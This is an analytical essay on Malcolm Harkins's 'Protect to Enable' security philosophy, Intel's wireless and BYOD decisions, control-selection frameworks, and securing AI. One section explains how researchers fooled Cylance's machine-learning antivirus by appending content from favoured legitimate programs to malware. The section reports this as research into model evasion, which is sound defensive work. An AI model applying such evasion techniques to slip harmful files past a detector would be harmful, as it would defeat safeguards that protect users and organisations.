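# Malcolm Harkins's "Protect to Enable": security as a business enabler, and its application to AI adoption

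## The argument that security should enable the business

In 2011, Malcolm Harkins made "Protect to Enable" the mission of the information security group at the chipmaker Intel. The group was to find ways to let the business do what it wants to do, with enough protection to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Harkins (2016) gives the fullest account of the idea in *Managing Risk and Information Security*, the second edition of a book he first published in 2013. He was arguing against a common habit among security departments of refusing requests for new technology, or approving them with so many restrictions that hardly anyone can use the technology.

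A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for an organisation's information security. Much of the job is choosing and maintaining controls, which are technical or procedural measures that prevent, detect or respond to security risks. A firewall is a control, and so is a rule that two people must sign off a large payment.

Harkins came to security from finance. He has an economics degree and an MBA, but had no technical security background. In January 2002, after he had spent nearly ten years in business jobs at Intel, the company put him in charge of a new programme called Security and Business Continuity. Intel had set it up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Code Red and Nimda computer worms of the same year. He went on to become CISO, and in January 2013 Intel made him chief security and privacy officer, responsible for risk in the company's products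 as well as its internal systems. In June 2015 he left for the security software company Cylance. According to The Org's career profile *Malcolm Harkins*, he has been chief security and trust officer at HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, since October 2023.

In 2003 the mission of Intel's security group was to protect information assets and minimise disruption to the business. Harkins says this thinking changed in 2010, when he began asking his team why the group existed. They decided that it existed for the same reason as the rest of the IT department, to give the business capabilities that set it apart from competitors. Intel's *Information Security should Protect and Enable* adds a more practical reason: the IT department could not go on spending all its resources trying to block every threat. The new mission made enabling the business the goal, with protection as a condition.

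### Four premises

Chapter 1 of the book does not number its steps, but the argument rests on four claims.

The first premise is that a security team exists to serve its organisation. Businesses make money by taking risks, so a team whose only aim is to reduce risk works against its employer. Harkins adds, citing the psychologist Glynis Breakwell, that people trust those who seem to share their values, so employees are more likely to heed the security team's warnings if they think it is on their side. Hardly anyone would dispute this premise, but it leaves open whose interests count as the organisation's, which matters a good deal.

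Harkins next argues that restriction creates risk of its own, because people with work to do will find ways around it. He cites a 2011 survey by the network equipment maker Cisco in which 70 percent of employees said they frequently ignored IT policies, and 61 percent thought that protecting information and devices was somebody else's responsibility. His argument requires that people ignore strict policies more than lenient ones, but the survey shows only that they ignore policies.

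Harkins argues that restriction also makes a company less competitive because it slows the response to a changing market. He draws on a trap described in Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma*, in which a cautious company permits a new technology only for low-risk data or a few employees. The technology then brings too little benefit to justify its cost, so the company never adopts it. He also cites firms that make employees leave their laptops at home when they travel to countries where information theft is common. The traveller takes a blank machine instead, but still logs into company email and is just as vulnerable to a malicious link. The company has paid for a second laptop and made the trip less productive, but has removed only part of the danger.

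The fourth claim is that most new technology can reach an acceptable level of risk if security staff are involved before the decision is made. Harkins does not say this explicitly, but his instruction to work out how to say yes is good general advice only if the claim is true. He gives the example of a human resources department that wants to move its systems to a young cloud supplier and sees little risk in doing so. Security staff who take part in the purchase can ask where employees' personal data will go and what happens if the supplier's systems fail on payday.

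The argument depends mostly on this last premise. A technology may be too dangerous to use even if the company badly wants it, its staff are already bringing it in without approval, and its competitors already have it.

### What happened at Intel

The book tests the argument on two decisions, and the earlier one is more persuasive. In 2002 many companies avoided office wireless networks because of the cost or the risk of eavesdropping. Harkins's team thought wireless would make people more productive by letting them work from meeting rooms and cafeterias. But Intel restricted it at first, or charged departments extra to connect. Departments responded by buying their own access points, the devices that link laptops to a network by radio, and running them insecurely. The restriction, which was meant to protect Intel's network, had created unguarded ways into it. The security group then backed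 wireless across the company, with encrypted traffic and checks on which devices could connect. By 2004 wireless was available throughout Intel, and Harkins says that productivity rose and risk fell.

This is good evidence that the workaround mechanism exists, but it is harder to say how strong it is in general. A department can buy an access point out of its own budget and plug it in, which is not true of every technology a company might refuse. The fee also makes the case harder to interpret, since some departments may have been avoiding a charge rather than a security rule. Harkins does not say how many rogue access points there were, and he gives no measurements of the productivity or the risk. Intel, whose processors went into laptops, also had a commercial reason to favor wireless offices that a bank would not have had.

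Smartphones took longer. For years Intel refused to let employees use their own phones for work, citing privacy and data theft. Demand grew as the iPhone caught on, and the security group worked out controls and rules of use with the legal and human resources departments. From early 2010 employees could read company email and calendars on their own phones. A white paper from Intel's IT department shows that about 140 personally owned handhelds had access to company data in 2009 and about 8,600 in 2010. Route Fifty's *One way to manage BYOD* (2012) reported that by 2011 Intel had 17,000 of them, out of 29,000 devices in all (BYOD stands for "bring your own device"). An Intel brief from November 2012 put the number of personal smartphones at almost 21,000.

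Intel used several options between banning personal devices and giving them full access. Its *Maintaining IT Security while Allowing Personal Hand-Held Devices in the Enterprise* (2010) describes safeguards for data and intellectual property, and Route Fifty describes a screening process with five general criteria for deciding which devices to admit. Intel also kept the phones off its office Wi-Fi at first, so employees on campus had to rely on the mobile phone network. Intel's *Evolving the Mobile Employee Hotspot for IT Consumerization* describes a separate guest network that had let visitors and contractors get their own devices online since 2005.

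The phone programme supports a narrower claim than the wireless network does. Harkins could argue that allowing wireless lowered the risk, but for phones he has to argue that the benefit was worth the risk. He reports that Intel's employees asked for phone access, but not that they had been bringing phones in secretly, so the case offers little evidence about workarounds. High uptake shows that people wanted the service, but it doesn't measure how much data leaked. For the productivity gains, he cites papers by Intel's own staff. Intel's *Benefits of Enabling Personal Handheld Devices in the Enterprise* calls the programme a success, but this is the IT department's assessment of its own work. Intel's people also did not think the risk had gone away. eWeek reported that in a survey by Dell and Intel, most business leaders agreed that personal devices create more security risk.

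Harkins also points to Compeau and colleagues' case study of the phone programme, which Ivey Business School in Canada published in 2013. By his account, the school selected the programme because it had succeeded, so the study can show how one company managed the change but not how often such changes go well.

A third episode, in which Harkins criticizes his own decision, may be the most instructive. Some years before the phone episode, a damaging worm got into Intel's network from an employee's personal computer. The security group cut off every device that the IT department did not manage, and Harkins vowed never to let such machines back. The ban reduced the risk of infection, but it also meant that Intel had to issue company PCs to contract workers, which cost money and gave those workers broader access to the internal network than they would otherwise have had. Harkins now calls this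 "target fixation", a term from military aviation for pilots who concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into it. He concedes that some of the technology that later made personal devices manageable did not exist at the time, which suggests that the ban may have been defensible when he imposed it and that his mistake was treating it as permanent.

This evidence all comes from one large technology company, Intel, and mostly from people who worked on the decisions they describe. It shows that restriction can backfire and that a company can reverse a ban without obvious disaster. But it doesn't compare Intel with a firm that kept its ban, and it includes no figures linking either decision to Intel's position against competitors. Intel's success in securing two technologies also doesn't show that most others can be secured too.

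### From a balance to "tuned to target"

For a few years after 2011 Harkins described security as a balancing act between open access, which lets people and information move faster, and locking things down. He gave up the image once his job had grown to cover the security and privacy of Intel's products. Anyone who talks of a balance has already assumed that more of one thing means less of the other, and he thought security people should not start from that assumption. His replacement is "tuned to target", in which the team adjusts five variables together:

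- Risk and compliance: whether a solution meets security, privacy and legal requirements, given how much risk the organisation will tolerate.
- Cost and maintenance: the total cost of the controls, including their upkeep.
- Productivity and user experience: how far the controls get in people's way, which Harkins calls control friction.
- Market objectives: the company's commercial goals, such as a larger market share.
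- Customer needs: customers' privacy and security, along with their overall experience.

He calls this a multivariate equation, but it has no weights or units, so nobody can solve it. It does change the order of work, in that the team first looks for a solution that improves several variables at once and trades one against another only if it can't find one. At Intel, for example, properly secured wireless access points made people more productive and closed the holes that the departments had opened. Someone who began by asking how much safety to give up for convenience might never have looked for that solution.

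Harkins admits that trade-offs will sometimes remain. In 2012, for example, Intel's IT department considered paying employees a stipend to buy their own work PCs. Intel surveyed more than 5,000 employees, and 72 percent favoured the idea. But a net stipend of $1,000 each would have cost $11 million, and the department decided against it because it was not cost effective. The model has no rule for which variable should decide such cases, and it lists customers' security beside market share without saying which takes priority.

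Chapter 1 also lists nine "irrefutable laws of information risk". They are rules of thumb from experience, and Harkins credits earlier security writers for some of the thinking. Laws 8 and 6 are central to the argument. Law 8, that controls create friction, restates the premise about workarounds: if a control slows people down enough, they will find a way round it, which creates a new risk for the company. Law 6 is that a control becomes less effective over time, because attackers adapt while the control stays the same. Harkins's example is defences against attacks that flood a website with traffic. When the attacks became rarer, companies stopped building up these defences while moving more of their business online, so the attacks did more damage when they returned. This law makes it harder for a security team to favour approval, because the team must keep rechecking approvals that were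 safe when it gave them.

Law 9 is that the obligation to do the right thing grows with digital opportunities. It is the only moral claim among the laws, and chapter 9 expands it into the view that companies should treat security and privacy as a responsibility to society, as they have come to treat pollution.

The remaining six laws explain why attacks succeed and where defenders might stop them. People share more than they should (law 1). Software always contains errors (2), some background processes must always run, which gives attackers a way in (3), and users click on what they see (4). Security tools have exploitable flaws like any other software (5). Malicious code cannot do harm until it runs (7), so defenders have one last chance to catch it.

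### The rubber-stamp objection

A security officer whose mission is to enable the business may end up approving whatever the business wants. A new product has a launch date and a revenue forecast, while the breach it might lead to is uncertain and distant. "Acceptable" risk has no fixed meaning, so the officer can interpret it to fit a decision the company has already made. An officer who has told everyone that security must stop saying no has also made it harder to reject a project.

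Harkins's own examples support this objection. In chapter 2 he retells the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised against launching in the cold because their data linked low temperatures to trouble with the seals on the booster rockets. NASA reacted badly, the contractor's general manager reportedly declared the question a "management decision", and the managers enabled their customer by recommending a launch. Harkins also describes the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in rear-end collisions. Ford knew of the danger before production and calculated that paying off lawsuits would be cheaper than the repair. His diagnosis is "ethical fading", in which people who frame a choice purely as a business decision stop noticing that it is also an ethical one. He does not mention that a method which adjusts risk together with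 cost and market objectives could go wrong in the same way.

He never takes up the objection by name, but chapters 2 and 9 suggest a reply, which draws partly on the *Titanic*. British regulations required the ship to carry 16 lifeboats. It carried 20, which had room for fewer than half of the 2,224 people on board, and more than 1,500 died. The owners had dealt with the risk of breaking the rules but overlooked the risk of people drowning. Harkins concludes that a company has to ask whether it or its customers are ultimately at risk. Applied to his own mission statement, this would mean that a risk must be acceptable from the point of view of the people who bear it. That standard would prevent a good deal of rubber-stamping. It would still favor approving projects with better safeguards, since the ship could have sailed with more lifeboats.

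In Chapter 9, Harkins turns the same thought into a duty. After the large data breaches of 2014 and 2015, he took part in a discussion among security executives about a minimum standard of care. Some wanted a standard that would limit their companies' liability. He argued for one that would protect customers, reasoning that a company that protects its customers also limits its liability, whereas one that focuses on liability will probably neglect its customers. He is convincing about the danger of focusing on liability, but he understates how far a company's interests can conflict with its customers' safety. Ford calculated that it would cost less to leave its customers in danger, and the duty has to hold in such cases even though self-interest gives the company no reason to follow it.

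The last part of the reply is Harkins's view that a CISO should share responsibility for the decision equally with the other executives and the board, and should risk their career, if need be, to make sure the board hears about the problem. He complains that some security managers merely keep a risk register, listing the risks, estimating the costs and letting other executives choose. He compares this to the "GM salute", described in an investigation into the faulty General Motors ignition switches that killed at least 13 people, in which people sat in meetings with folded arms pointing at somebody else. Sharing responsibility answers the charge of rubber-stamping, because an officer who shares the blame has a reason to object.

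In the chapters that make the case for Protect to Enable, Harkins does not say when security should object to a technology. He sets no threshold of harm, names no class of technology that a company should refuse, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. In Chapter 3 he writes that good governance defines who can block a decision, but he does not say whether the CISO should be among them. Later in the book he sets out the trust calculation, a scoring system that can deny particular access requests but is not a way to decide whether to refuse a whole technology.

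The book is also unclear about what a CISO should do after losing the argument. Harkins holds up doctors and accountants as models because their professional standards may require them to break ranks with an employer. Yet in chapter 10 he tells CISOs who disagree with a decision to voice their values, then commit to the decision and share full accountability for it. He suggests that companies prepare for hard cases by writing down security and privacy principles based on their corporate values. These principles would matter, for example, when a plan is legal but conflicts with the company's approach to protecting customer data, or when a level of protection would delay an important launch. He wants the CISO to speak up in such cases but does not say how the decision should go.

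## Control friction, the 9 Box and the trust calculation

In chapter 7 of the book, Harkins advises companies on how to choose controls for a technology they have agreed to use. He starts with control friction, the degree to which a control slows users or business processes. A two-minute login has friction, and so does a rule that every new supplier must wait a month for a security review. Harkins compares friction to the drag on a moving object, except that a security team can decide how much of it to apply.

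Suppose the approved file-sharing service is so slow that a department signs up for a free one. Harkins's law 8 already covers this kind of workaround. Chapter 7 adds that the security team can't see what happens there, so it can often respond only after the fact. In this example, the team can't block malicious files on the free service and probably won't learn of a theft until it's over. The workaround also costs money, because data ends up scattered and the company loses its bulk discounts.

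If employees put up with the control instead, the company slows down and may in time lose its market lead, as Harkins argued earlier. High friction therefore does damage whether or not employees comply. Intel's rogue wireless access points are a real example of employees working around a control, but chapter 7 has no example of a company that obeyed its own controls and lost its market.

### The 9 Box of Controls

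Harkins sorts controls by what they do and by how much human work they need. Prevention stops something harmful before it affects anyone, detection finds something malicious that has already got in, and response is the reaction to it. Each can be automated, semi-automated or manual, which gives nine cells. The examples below do not come from the book.

| | Automated | Semi-automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
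| Response | Software cuts an infected laptop off from the network | Software proposes cutting the laptop off and a technician approves | A technician wipes and rebuilds the laptop |
| Detection | Software raises an alarm about an unusual login | Software lists odd logins and an analyst picks out the suspicious ones | An analyst reads through the login records |
| Prevention | Software blocks a malicious file before it runs | Software holds a doubtful attachment until an analyst releases it | A manager checks each request for access before granting it |

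Risk rises from prevention to detection to response. A company that relies on detection and response has accepted that attackers will get in, and the damage depends on how long its staff take to notice and contain them. Cost rises from automated to manual because people do more of the work. The claim about cost is plausible for a large company with a steady stream of attacks, but a firm with three infections a year might find it cheaper to rebuild three laptops than to buy software that automates the work.

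Friction is the third dimension, and controls in the same cell can differ greatly in how much they cause. Blocking known malicious files and blocking every program the IT department hasn't approved are both automated prevention, but the first will bother hardly anyone, while the second could stop many employees from working. In a 2016 article now on the website of BlackBerry, which bought Cylance in 2019, Harkins criticises products that prevent attacks automatically but cause so much friction that they create other costs and risks.

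Some controls span more than one cell of the 9 Box. In an example from chapter 7, a user tries to download hundreds of documents, and the system releases only ten at a time and alerts the user's manager, who can restore the normal speed. This control both detects and slows a possible theft, and it combines automated steps with a manager's decision.

Harkins's rule for using the grid is to demand controls that keep moving "down and to the left", towards less risk, less cost and less friction. In the 2016 article he complains that most of the security industry sits in the opposite corner, around manual response, because it profits from the insecurity of computing. (Cylance, where he then worked, sold automated prevention.)

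He later called the result "expense in depth". The phrase plays on defence in depth, the practice of layering controls so that one catches what another misses. Harkins (2019) argues in *The Rise of the Cyber Industrial Complex and Expense in Depth* that the industry has turned this practice into a spending cycle, in which customers keep adding layers to make up for controls that failed. He proposes comparing controls by their total cost instead, which in the book includes deployment and maintenance. The book lists friction as a separate variable, although Harkins says the workarounds it causes also cost money.

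In an example with invented numbers, a company faces 1,000 malware attempts a year. With no prevention, staff spend four hours cleaning up each one by hand. The company considers software that stops 99 percent of the attempts but also blocks 200 harmless files a year, each of which takes somebody half an hour to deal with. The last row shows the same software with a prevention rate of only 50 percent.

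| | Attempts that get through | Clean-up hours | Hours lost to wrong blocks | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual response | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Automated prevention, 99% | 10 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Automated prevention, 50% | 500 | 2,000 | 100 | 2,100 |

If the software stops 99 percent of malware, dealing with wrong blocks takes more time than cleaning up the malware that gets through. Halving the wrong blocks would save 50 hours, while stopping all the remaining malware would save 40, so the company should work on reducing friction next. At 50 percent, it should work on stopping more malware first, because clean-up takes twenty times as long as dealing with wrong blocks. Automated prevention still takes less time than manual response, so the order of the cells doesn't change despite the large drop in performance. But the saving falls from 3,860 hours to 1,900, and the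 price of the software, which the table leaves out, starts to matter.

The table also leaves out the damage the malware does before anyone cleans it up. One of the ten attempts that get through might empty the customer database, and staff hours don't measure that loss. The first row also makes manual response look better than it is, because it assumes that somebody notices all 1,000 infections.

### Saying yes with limits

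The 9 Box is for choosing controls. For deciding who may reach which data, Harkins offers the trust calculation, part of a security architecture that his team designed at Intel. Under the traditional model a company either gives a user access to a system or refuses it, and the answer then stays the same. The trust calculation lets the answer change with the circumstances of each request. It has three inputs:

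- The source score rates whoever is asking. It covers how sure the system is of the person's identity, how secure the device is and how far the IT department manages it, and where the request comes from.
- The destination score rates what the person is asking for. It covers the application that holds the data, how sensitive the data is and how well the company could recover from its loss, and which part of the network it sits in.
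- The available controls are whatever the company can use to limit or watch the access, such as detailed logs and monitoring.

The system adds the two scores to get an initial level of trust, then takes the available controls into account. It can allow the request, deny it, or allow it with limitations, such as read-only access, closer monitoring, or a one-off download that disappears from the device when the job is done. A company that can only allow or deny access may have to refuse requests that a company with more controls could grant. Here "protect" and "enable" support each other, because extra controls let the company grant more requests.

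The company divides its network into security zones. Untrusted zones hold services such as email and calendars, which many devices may reach. Harkins calls these zones "shark tanks" because he expects attacks there. Selective zones serve contractors, business partners and employees on reasonably trustworthy devices, but hold no critical data. Trusted zones hold the company's most critical systems and data, such as factory networks and product designs. The company tightly restricts traffic between zones so that a break-in in one is less likely to spread.

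The book follows a salesperson through a working day. On the way to a customer, the salesperson uses a personal phone with limited security features and can see only a few customer details, such as recent orders. An intermediary program checks each request and gets the details from a company system in a trusted zone, so the phone never connects to that system directly. If the phone suddenly requests an unusually large number of customer records, which might mean it was stolen, the system blocks it and watches the employee's account more closely on every device. At the customer's site, the salesperson switches to a company laptop and can now see prices and create orders, still through the intermediary. Back at the office, on a trusted device in a trusted place, the salesperson gets direct access.

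This is much better than banning the phone, but the limits also create some friction. A salesperson who has only the phone and needs a price while the customer is waiting may start carrying a photograph of the price list.

Harkins gives no weights for the scores and no thresholds for the three outcomes. Because the method adds scores together, a strong result on one factor could offset a weak one on another. An employee whose identity is beyond doubt might then get in with a badly infected laptop, unless the company blocks such devices regardless of the total score. Harkins doesn't say whether it should. Chapter 7 also has no figures on how the calculation performed at Intel. The calculation depends on another part of the architecture, the software Harkins wants on every device, including those in the lower-trust zones, to stop more than 99 percent of malware. If that software misses something,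 the device's trust score will be too high.

### Can machine learning stop 99 percent of malware?

Traditional antivirus software looks for signatures, patterns that analysts have found in known malware, so a criminal can often evade it by altering the code slightly. Harkins's alternative is a machine learning model trained on many good and bad files. The model examines hundreds of thousands of characteristics of each new file and gives it a threat score. If the score is bad enough, the software blocks the file. He writes that this can stop more than 99 percent of malware before it runs, but cites no test for the figure. In the 2016 article he stretches the claim to 99 percent or more of "risks that could occur".

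There was some evidence that the approach worked on new malware. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) mentions a Cylance-commissioned test by SE Labs in which a 2015 version of the company's software detected malicious programs that first appeared in 2016 and 2018. But nobody had designed those programs to evade Cylance's model.

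In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security firm, published a way to get malicious files past the model. They had bought Cylance's product and taken it apart to see how it scored files. Cylance had given certain legitimate programs special treatment so that the product would not block them by mistake. The researchers found that if they added harmless material from one of those programs to a malicious file, the model would usually rate the file as safe, although the malicious code was unchanged. The score for WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from -1,000 to 545 on a scale from -1,000 (worst) to 1,000 (best).

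The method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The researchers then tried 384 more malicious files. Vice puts the success rate on these at about 84 percent, while SearchSecurity quotes the researchers as saying "close to 90%". They also ran malicious files on a machine protected by the product to see whether it would recognise them by their behaviour, but it did not. The whole project, including the write-up, took about a week.

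Skylight published without giving the company a chance to prepare a fix, according to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*. Ashkenazy said he and Zini did not regard the problem as an ordinary software vulnerability. Three days later BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that it was a universal bypass, saying the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company said it had added checks for tampering, strengthened the model against overweighting certain features, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In the company's own tests, the technique worked 50 percent of the time.

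The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, was more sceptical. In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), it judged that an attacker would need little effort at either success rate. It expected the patch to stop the published trick, but thought the remaining features almost certainly allowed others, because researchers had fooled similar models in areas such as facial recognition.

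This shows that the product's prevention rate holds only while attackers don't study the product. It doesn't show what share of ordinary malware the product was stopping in 2019, which could have been 99 percent. If every attacker in the invented example had used the trick, Cylance's own figure of 50 percent would put the example company in the bottom row of the table, at 2,100 hours. With 85 percent getting through, which is roughly what the researchers found, the total would be 3,500 hours, close to the total with no prevention.

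Harkins's laws 5 and 6, on flaws in security tools and the decay of controls, predict this. In chapter 6 he describes how malware authors buy security products and test their code against them before releasing it. Skylight did much the same. Harkins expects a learning system to escape law 6 because it keeps adapting, but the copy of the model on a customer's computer doesn't change between updates. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the company retrained its models about every six months.

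The bypass is also a problem for the rule about moving down and to the left. Cylance had favoured the legitimate programs to reduce friction, and this bias let the malware through. Ashkenazy doubted that the company could easily remove it without bringing back the false alarms. Low risk and low friction were competing, at least for a time, and the 9 Box cannot show how much of one a company is giving up for the other.

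The usual remedy is to add layers. Ashkenazy and Zini recommended using machine learning mainly for unknown files and checking its verdicts with older techniques, and CERT gave similar advice. The researchers accepted that such a product would need more computing power and more frequent updates, the opposite of what Cylance's marketing had promised. BlackBerry's *How Traditional Controls Fail Where Learning Systems Succeed* lists the chance to eliminate other layers of control, including encryption, among the benefits of learning systems. That was bad advice, because a malware detector can't replace encryption in protecting data on a stolen laptop. Harkins is more careful in his book, where he calls defence in depth "as essential as ever" and wants companies to plan for surviving the attacks that get through. Some of what he calls expense in depth is therefore money well spent, and a buyer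 needs a way to tell which layers are worth having.

### The problem of measurement

The 9 Box ranks controls but has no units for risk or friction. A company can't use it to choose between an automated preventive control that annoys everyone and a semi-automated detective control that nobody notices. The invented example avoided this problem by counting hours, which works for clean-up and wrongly blocked files but not for a stolen customer database.

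Harkins is not the only one who lacks good measurements. In *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, Agrafiotis, Creese and colleagues (2016) reviewed the academic and industry literature and interviewed security and insurance professionals. They found little scientific evidence of clear ways to measure how effective controls are, and many organisations did not understand well how to do it. They noted that security teams without such measures tend to argue for their budgets by describing what could go wrong.

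In a later study from the same university, *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021) had 30 practitioners rate 20 standard controls and interviewed seven. The typical rating for every control was "effective" or better, and opinions on the least effective ones were too divided to support a conclusion. Incident response was among the three controls that respondents most often named as most effective, but Harkins's grid puts response in the riskiest row. The sample is small and the margins are narrow, so this is weak evidence against his ordering.

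The interviews are more useful. One practitioner said that a control might work fully on the day a company installs it but almost certainly would not a month or six months later, which is the same point as law 6. Others stressed that controls depend on each other. Training staff to report suspicious emails, for instance, achieves little unless somebody is ready to act on the reports. A company therefore can't judge a preventive control properly from its cell in the grid alone, because the control's value depends on the controls in the other cells.

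Harkins's answer is the total cost of controls, which he developed after the book. His 2019 RSA Conference talk, *Expense in Depth*, was to present a model with ten main drivers of cost and risk, according to its abstract. A colleague, John McClurg, gave a session on the same model that year, and BlackBerry's *Expense in Depth* (2019) said attendees would be able to measure their own organisation's total. Neither description includes a formula or explains how to quantify risk.

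Harkins has a more promising idea in an article he wrote shortly before the talk. He argues that after a breach the security profession should insist on identifying which controls failed, so that everyone can see which products work and which only create a false sense of security. If enough companies did this, it would produce some of the evidence that the Oxford researchers could not find. But companies would have to publish their failures, which few want to do. Investigating breaches would also reveal little about friction, because a control that only wastes people's time never causes one.

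## Applying the idea to machine learning and generative AI at work

In the 2016 edition of his book, Harkins writes about artificial intelligence mainly as a tool for people who use or defend computers. In Chapter 8, on emerging technology, he spends one paragraph on AI in general, saying that it finds patterns in data, translates speech, will play a part in self-driving cars and may one day advise managers on how to run a business. In a later passage on security, he writes that Cylance's software could tell good files from bad in milliseconds, and that in 2015 the company showed it running on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer with the kind of processor found in many appliances. He also suggests that AI might take over the trust calculation, which determines how much access each user should get.

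Neither passage mentions that somebody might attack the model itself. In the same chapter, Harkins warns that security features built into hardware can do more harm than good if attackers get control of them, but he does not extend the warning to a model that decides which files may run.

### From a defender's tool to something that needs defending

Chris Sestito led threat research at Cylance when its model was bypassed in 2019. He had to deal with the bypass together with Jim Ballard and Tanner Burns, and in March 2022 the three founded HiddenLayer to protect other companies' models. Its early product monitored a model's inputs and outputs for signs of an attack, much as security software monitors a laptop.

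Harkins was responsible for the security of Cylance's products but left shortly before the researchers published. In a podcast interview posted on 14 March (ReversingLabs, 2025), he said Cylance had always known that such an attack was possible, but had seen none in the wild and thought its testing was a reasonable defence. He advised HiddenLayer's founders from the start and joined the company in October 2023.

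HiddenLayer (2023) announced that Harkins would be responsible for "enabling business growth" through trustworthy systems and for spreading good practice on AI risk among other security chiefs. In the same announcement, Harkins said HiddenLayer's approach to protecting AI systems was "crucial to enabling them". This applies Protect to Enable to the technology itself as well as to the company that uses it.

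### Why a company should secure its AI

Harkins's main argument is that if a company gets material benefit from AI, through higher revenue or lower costs, leaving its models unprotected creates an equally material risk. He made this argument in an interview of 30 July 2025 in *Cyber Means Business* (Goodchild, 2025). In accounting, "material" means large enough to matter to investors. In March 2025, he had cited a HiddenLayer survey of 250 IT security and data science leaders, 89 percent of whom said that at least some of their AI models were critical to the business.

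The conclusion is sensible, but the reasoning is hasty, because the damage an AI system can do depends more on what it can access than on how much it earns. A model that writes advertising copy might save a company millions, and if it failed, the company would mostly lose those savings. A little-used chatbot connected to the payroll could do far more damage than it was ever worth, yet a company that ranked its AI systems by benefit would protect the advertising model first.

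He also argues that "responsible AI" policies give false assurance. These policies usually deal with fairness, bias, transparency and accountability while a model is being built. Harkins objects that attackers can get round a model's built-in safeguards once it is in use, and then the promises no longer hold. He had made the same point in a filing that HiddenLayer (2024) submitted over his signature to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on 1 February 2024. He accepts there that companies need the ethical policies too. That concession matters because a model can write a biased job advertisement even when no attacker has touched it.

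The third claim is that existing security tools miss attacks on models. According to the filing, Cylance had strong controls and several security certifications in 2019, and none of them stopped the bypass. In the March 2025 interview, Harkins described a chart he had made comparing about 25 common enterprise controls with the known attacks on AI models. He coloured a control green if it was designed for the attack, yellow if it gave partial or indirect protection, and red if it was not designed for the attack. The result was "a sea of red with a little bit of yellow".

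The chart shows what the products are for, not how well they work. Harkins made a better argument in a conversation with another security executive, who saw no need for extra protection because the company used its model only internally. Harkins asked whether the company's sensitive databases and factory systems, which were also internal, had extra protection, and they did. He also pointed out that a company might scan an email attachment half a dozen times before anyone opens it, then download a model from a public website and build on it without scanning it.

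Much of the protection still comes from ordinary security, however. Forrester's *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* points out that AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in other software, act through a company's existing infrastructure. If that infrastructure is insecure, an agent can cause damage without any specialized attack on the model.

Harkins expects sceptics to ask why they haven't read about a business crippled by an attack on its AI. He answers that a company without the right sensors wouldn't know it had been attacked. This is a good reason to install sensors, but it doesn't show that attacks are common, because he could say the same if there were none.

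Harkins is less definite about who should be in charge. In the HiddenLayer survey, more than 70 percent of respondents said their organisation was still debating whether security, IT or the data scientists owned the controls on AI. Harkins complained that many companies had set up an AI committee without settling who decides what. Axios' *Clear AI governance frameworks are key to manage cyber risks, experts say* (2025) reported similar confusion, quoting an executive at the security company Rapid7 who called many companies' discussions of AI governance "woefully inadequate". In CyberScoop's *Putting an end to the AI cyber responsibility turf wars*, Harkins and Matt Keating of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton argue that governments, developers and the companies using AI share responsibility for securing it. They compare the developer to a builder who must follow the building code, and the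 company using the model to an occupant who must fit smoke detectors. This divides the work between organisations but leaves open who is responsible inside each company. Without a named person, shared responsibility could produce the "GM salute" that Harkins criticises in his book.

In the March 2025 interview, Harkins sets a threshold for unacceptable harm, which the book does not. He says his goal at Intel was to have no "material or significant event", and that the same goal applies to AI. His example is a faulty update from the antivirus maker McAfee in 2010, which disabled 26,562 Intel computers in seconds. Intel suffered no material impact, so by his standard security had done its job. Unlike "acceptable risk", this is a goal a company can check itself against. But it measures harm to the company, and a leak that ruins a few hundred customers might have no visible effect on a large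 firm's accounts. Harkins complains in the same interview that companies look at risk to themselves and not to others.

### Do bans drive staff to shadow AI?

Harkins himself applies his argument about workarounds to AI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many companies blocked it. In the March 2025 interview, he calls this ineffective because employees get around the block and the security team can no longer see what they are doing. The result is shadow AI, employees' use of AI tools that their organisation has not approved or cannot see. In July he told CISOs to be a "choice architect", someone who makes the safe option the easy one. They should offer an approved AI tool that filters what people type, keeps logs and limits access by job role. Otherwise, he said, "users will find workarounds".

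Harkins says a block is sometimes necessary but should be "tactical and temporary". This advice is clearer than anything in the book's case for saying yes, and it fits the lesson he drew from Intel's ban on personal computers.

Instead of blocking a tool, Harkins proposes what he calls the roundabout theory. Cars keep moving through a roundabout, drivers have to pay attention, and collisions tend to be less serious. He first applied the idea to social media. For ChatGPT, he suggests a screen that appears when an employee opens the site, warning them not to enter personal information or company secrets and that they will be accountable for mistakes. A manager writing a performance review might then ask for advice on coaching an abrasive employee without typing in the employee's name. Anyone who ignores the warning can expect discipline, including dismissal.

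Harkins guesses that simple measures like this would have removed "probably 95 percent of the risk". If he is right, the warning screen leaves 5 percent of the risk of unrestricted use. A ban leaves the risk from employees who keep using the tool in secret and don't see the warning. If they account for more than 5 percent of the original use, the ban is riskier than the screen. But if the screen removes only 60 percent of the risk, the ban is riskier only when more than 40 percent of the use continues. The case against bans therefore depends heavily on Harkins's offhand guess. A ban also gives up the tool's benefits, even if everyone obeys it.

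Harkins doesn't cite a survey of how many people keep using AI after their employer bans it. The HiddenLayer figures he quotes are about breaches, budgets and ownership. A survey showing that many employees use unapproved AI would have the same weakness as the Cisco survey in his book, unless it compared employers that ban AI with employers that allow it. Even that comparison could mislead, because banks and hospitals are probably quicker to ban AI, and their staff may be more used to following rules.

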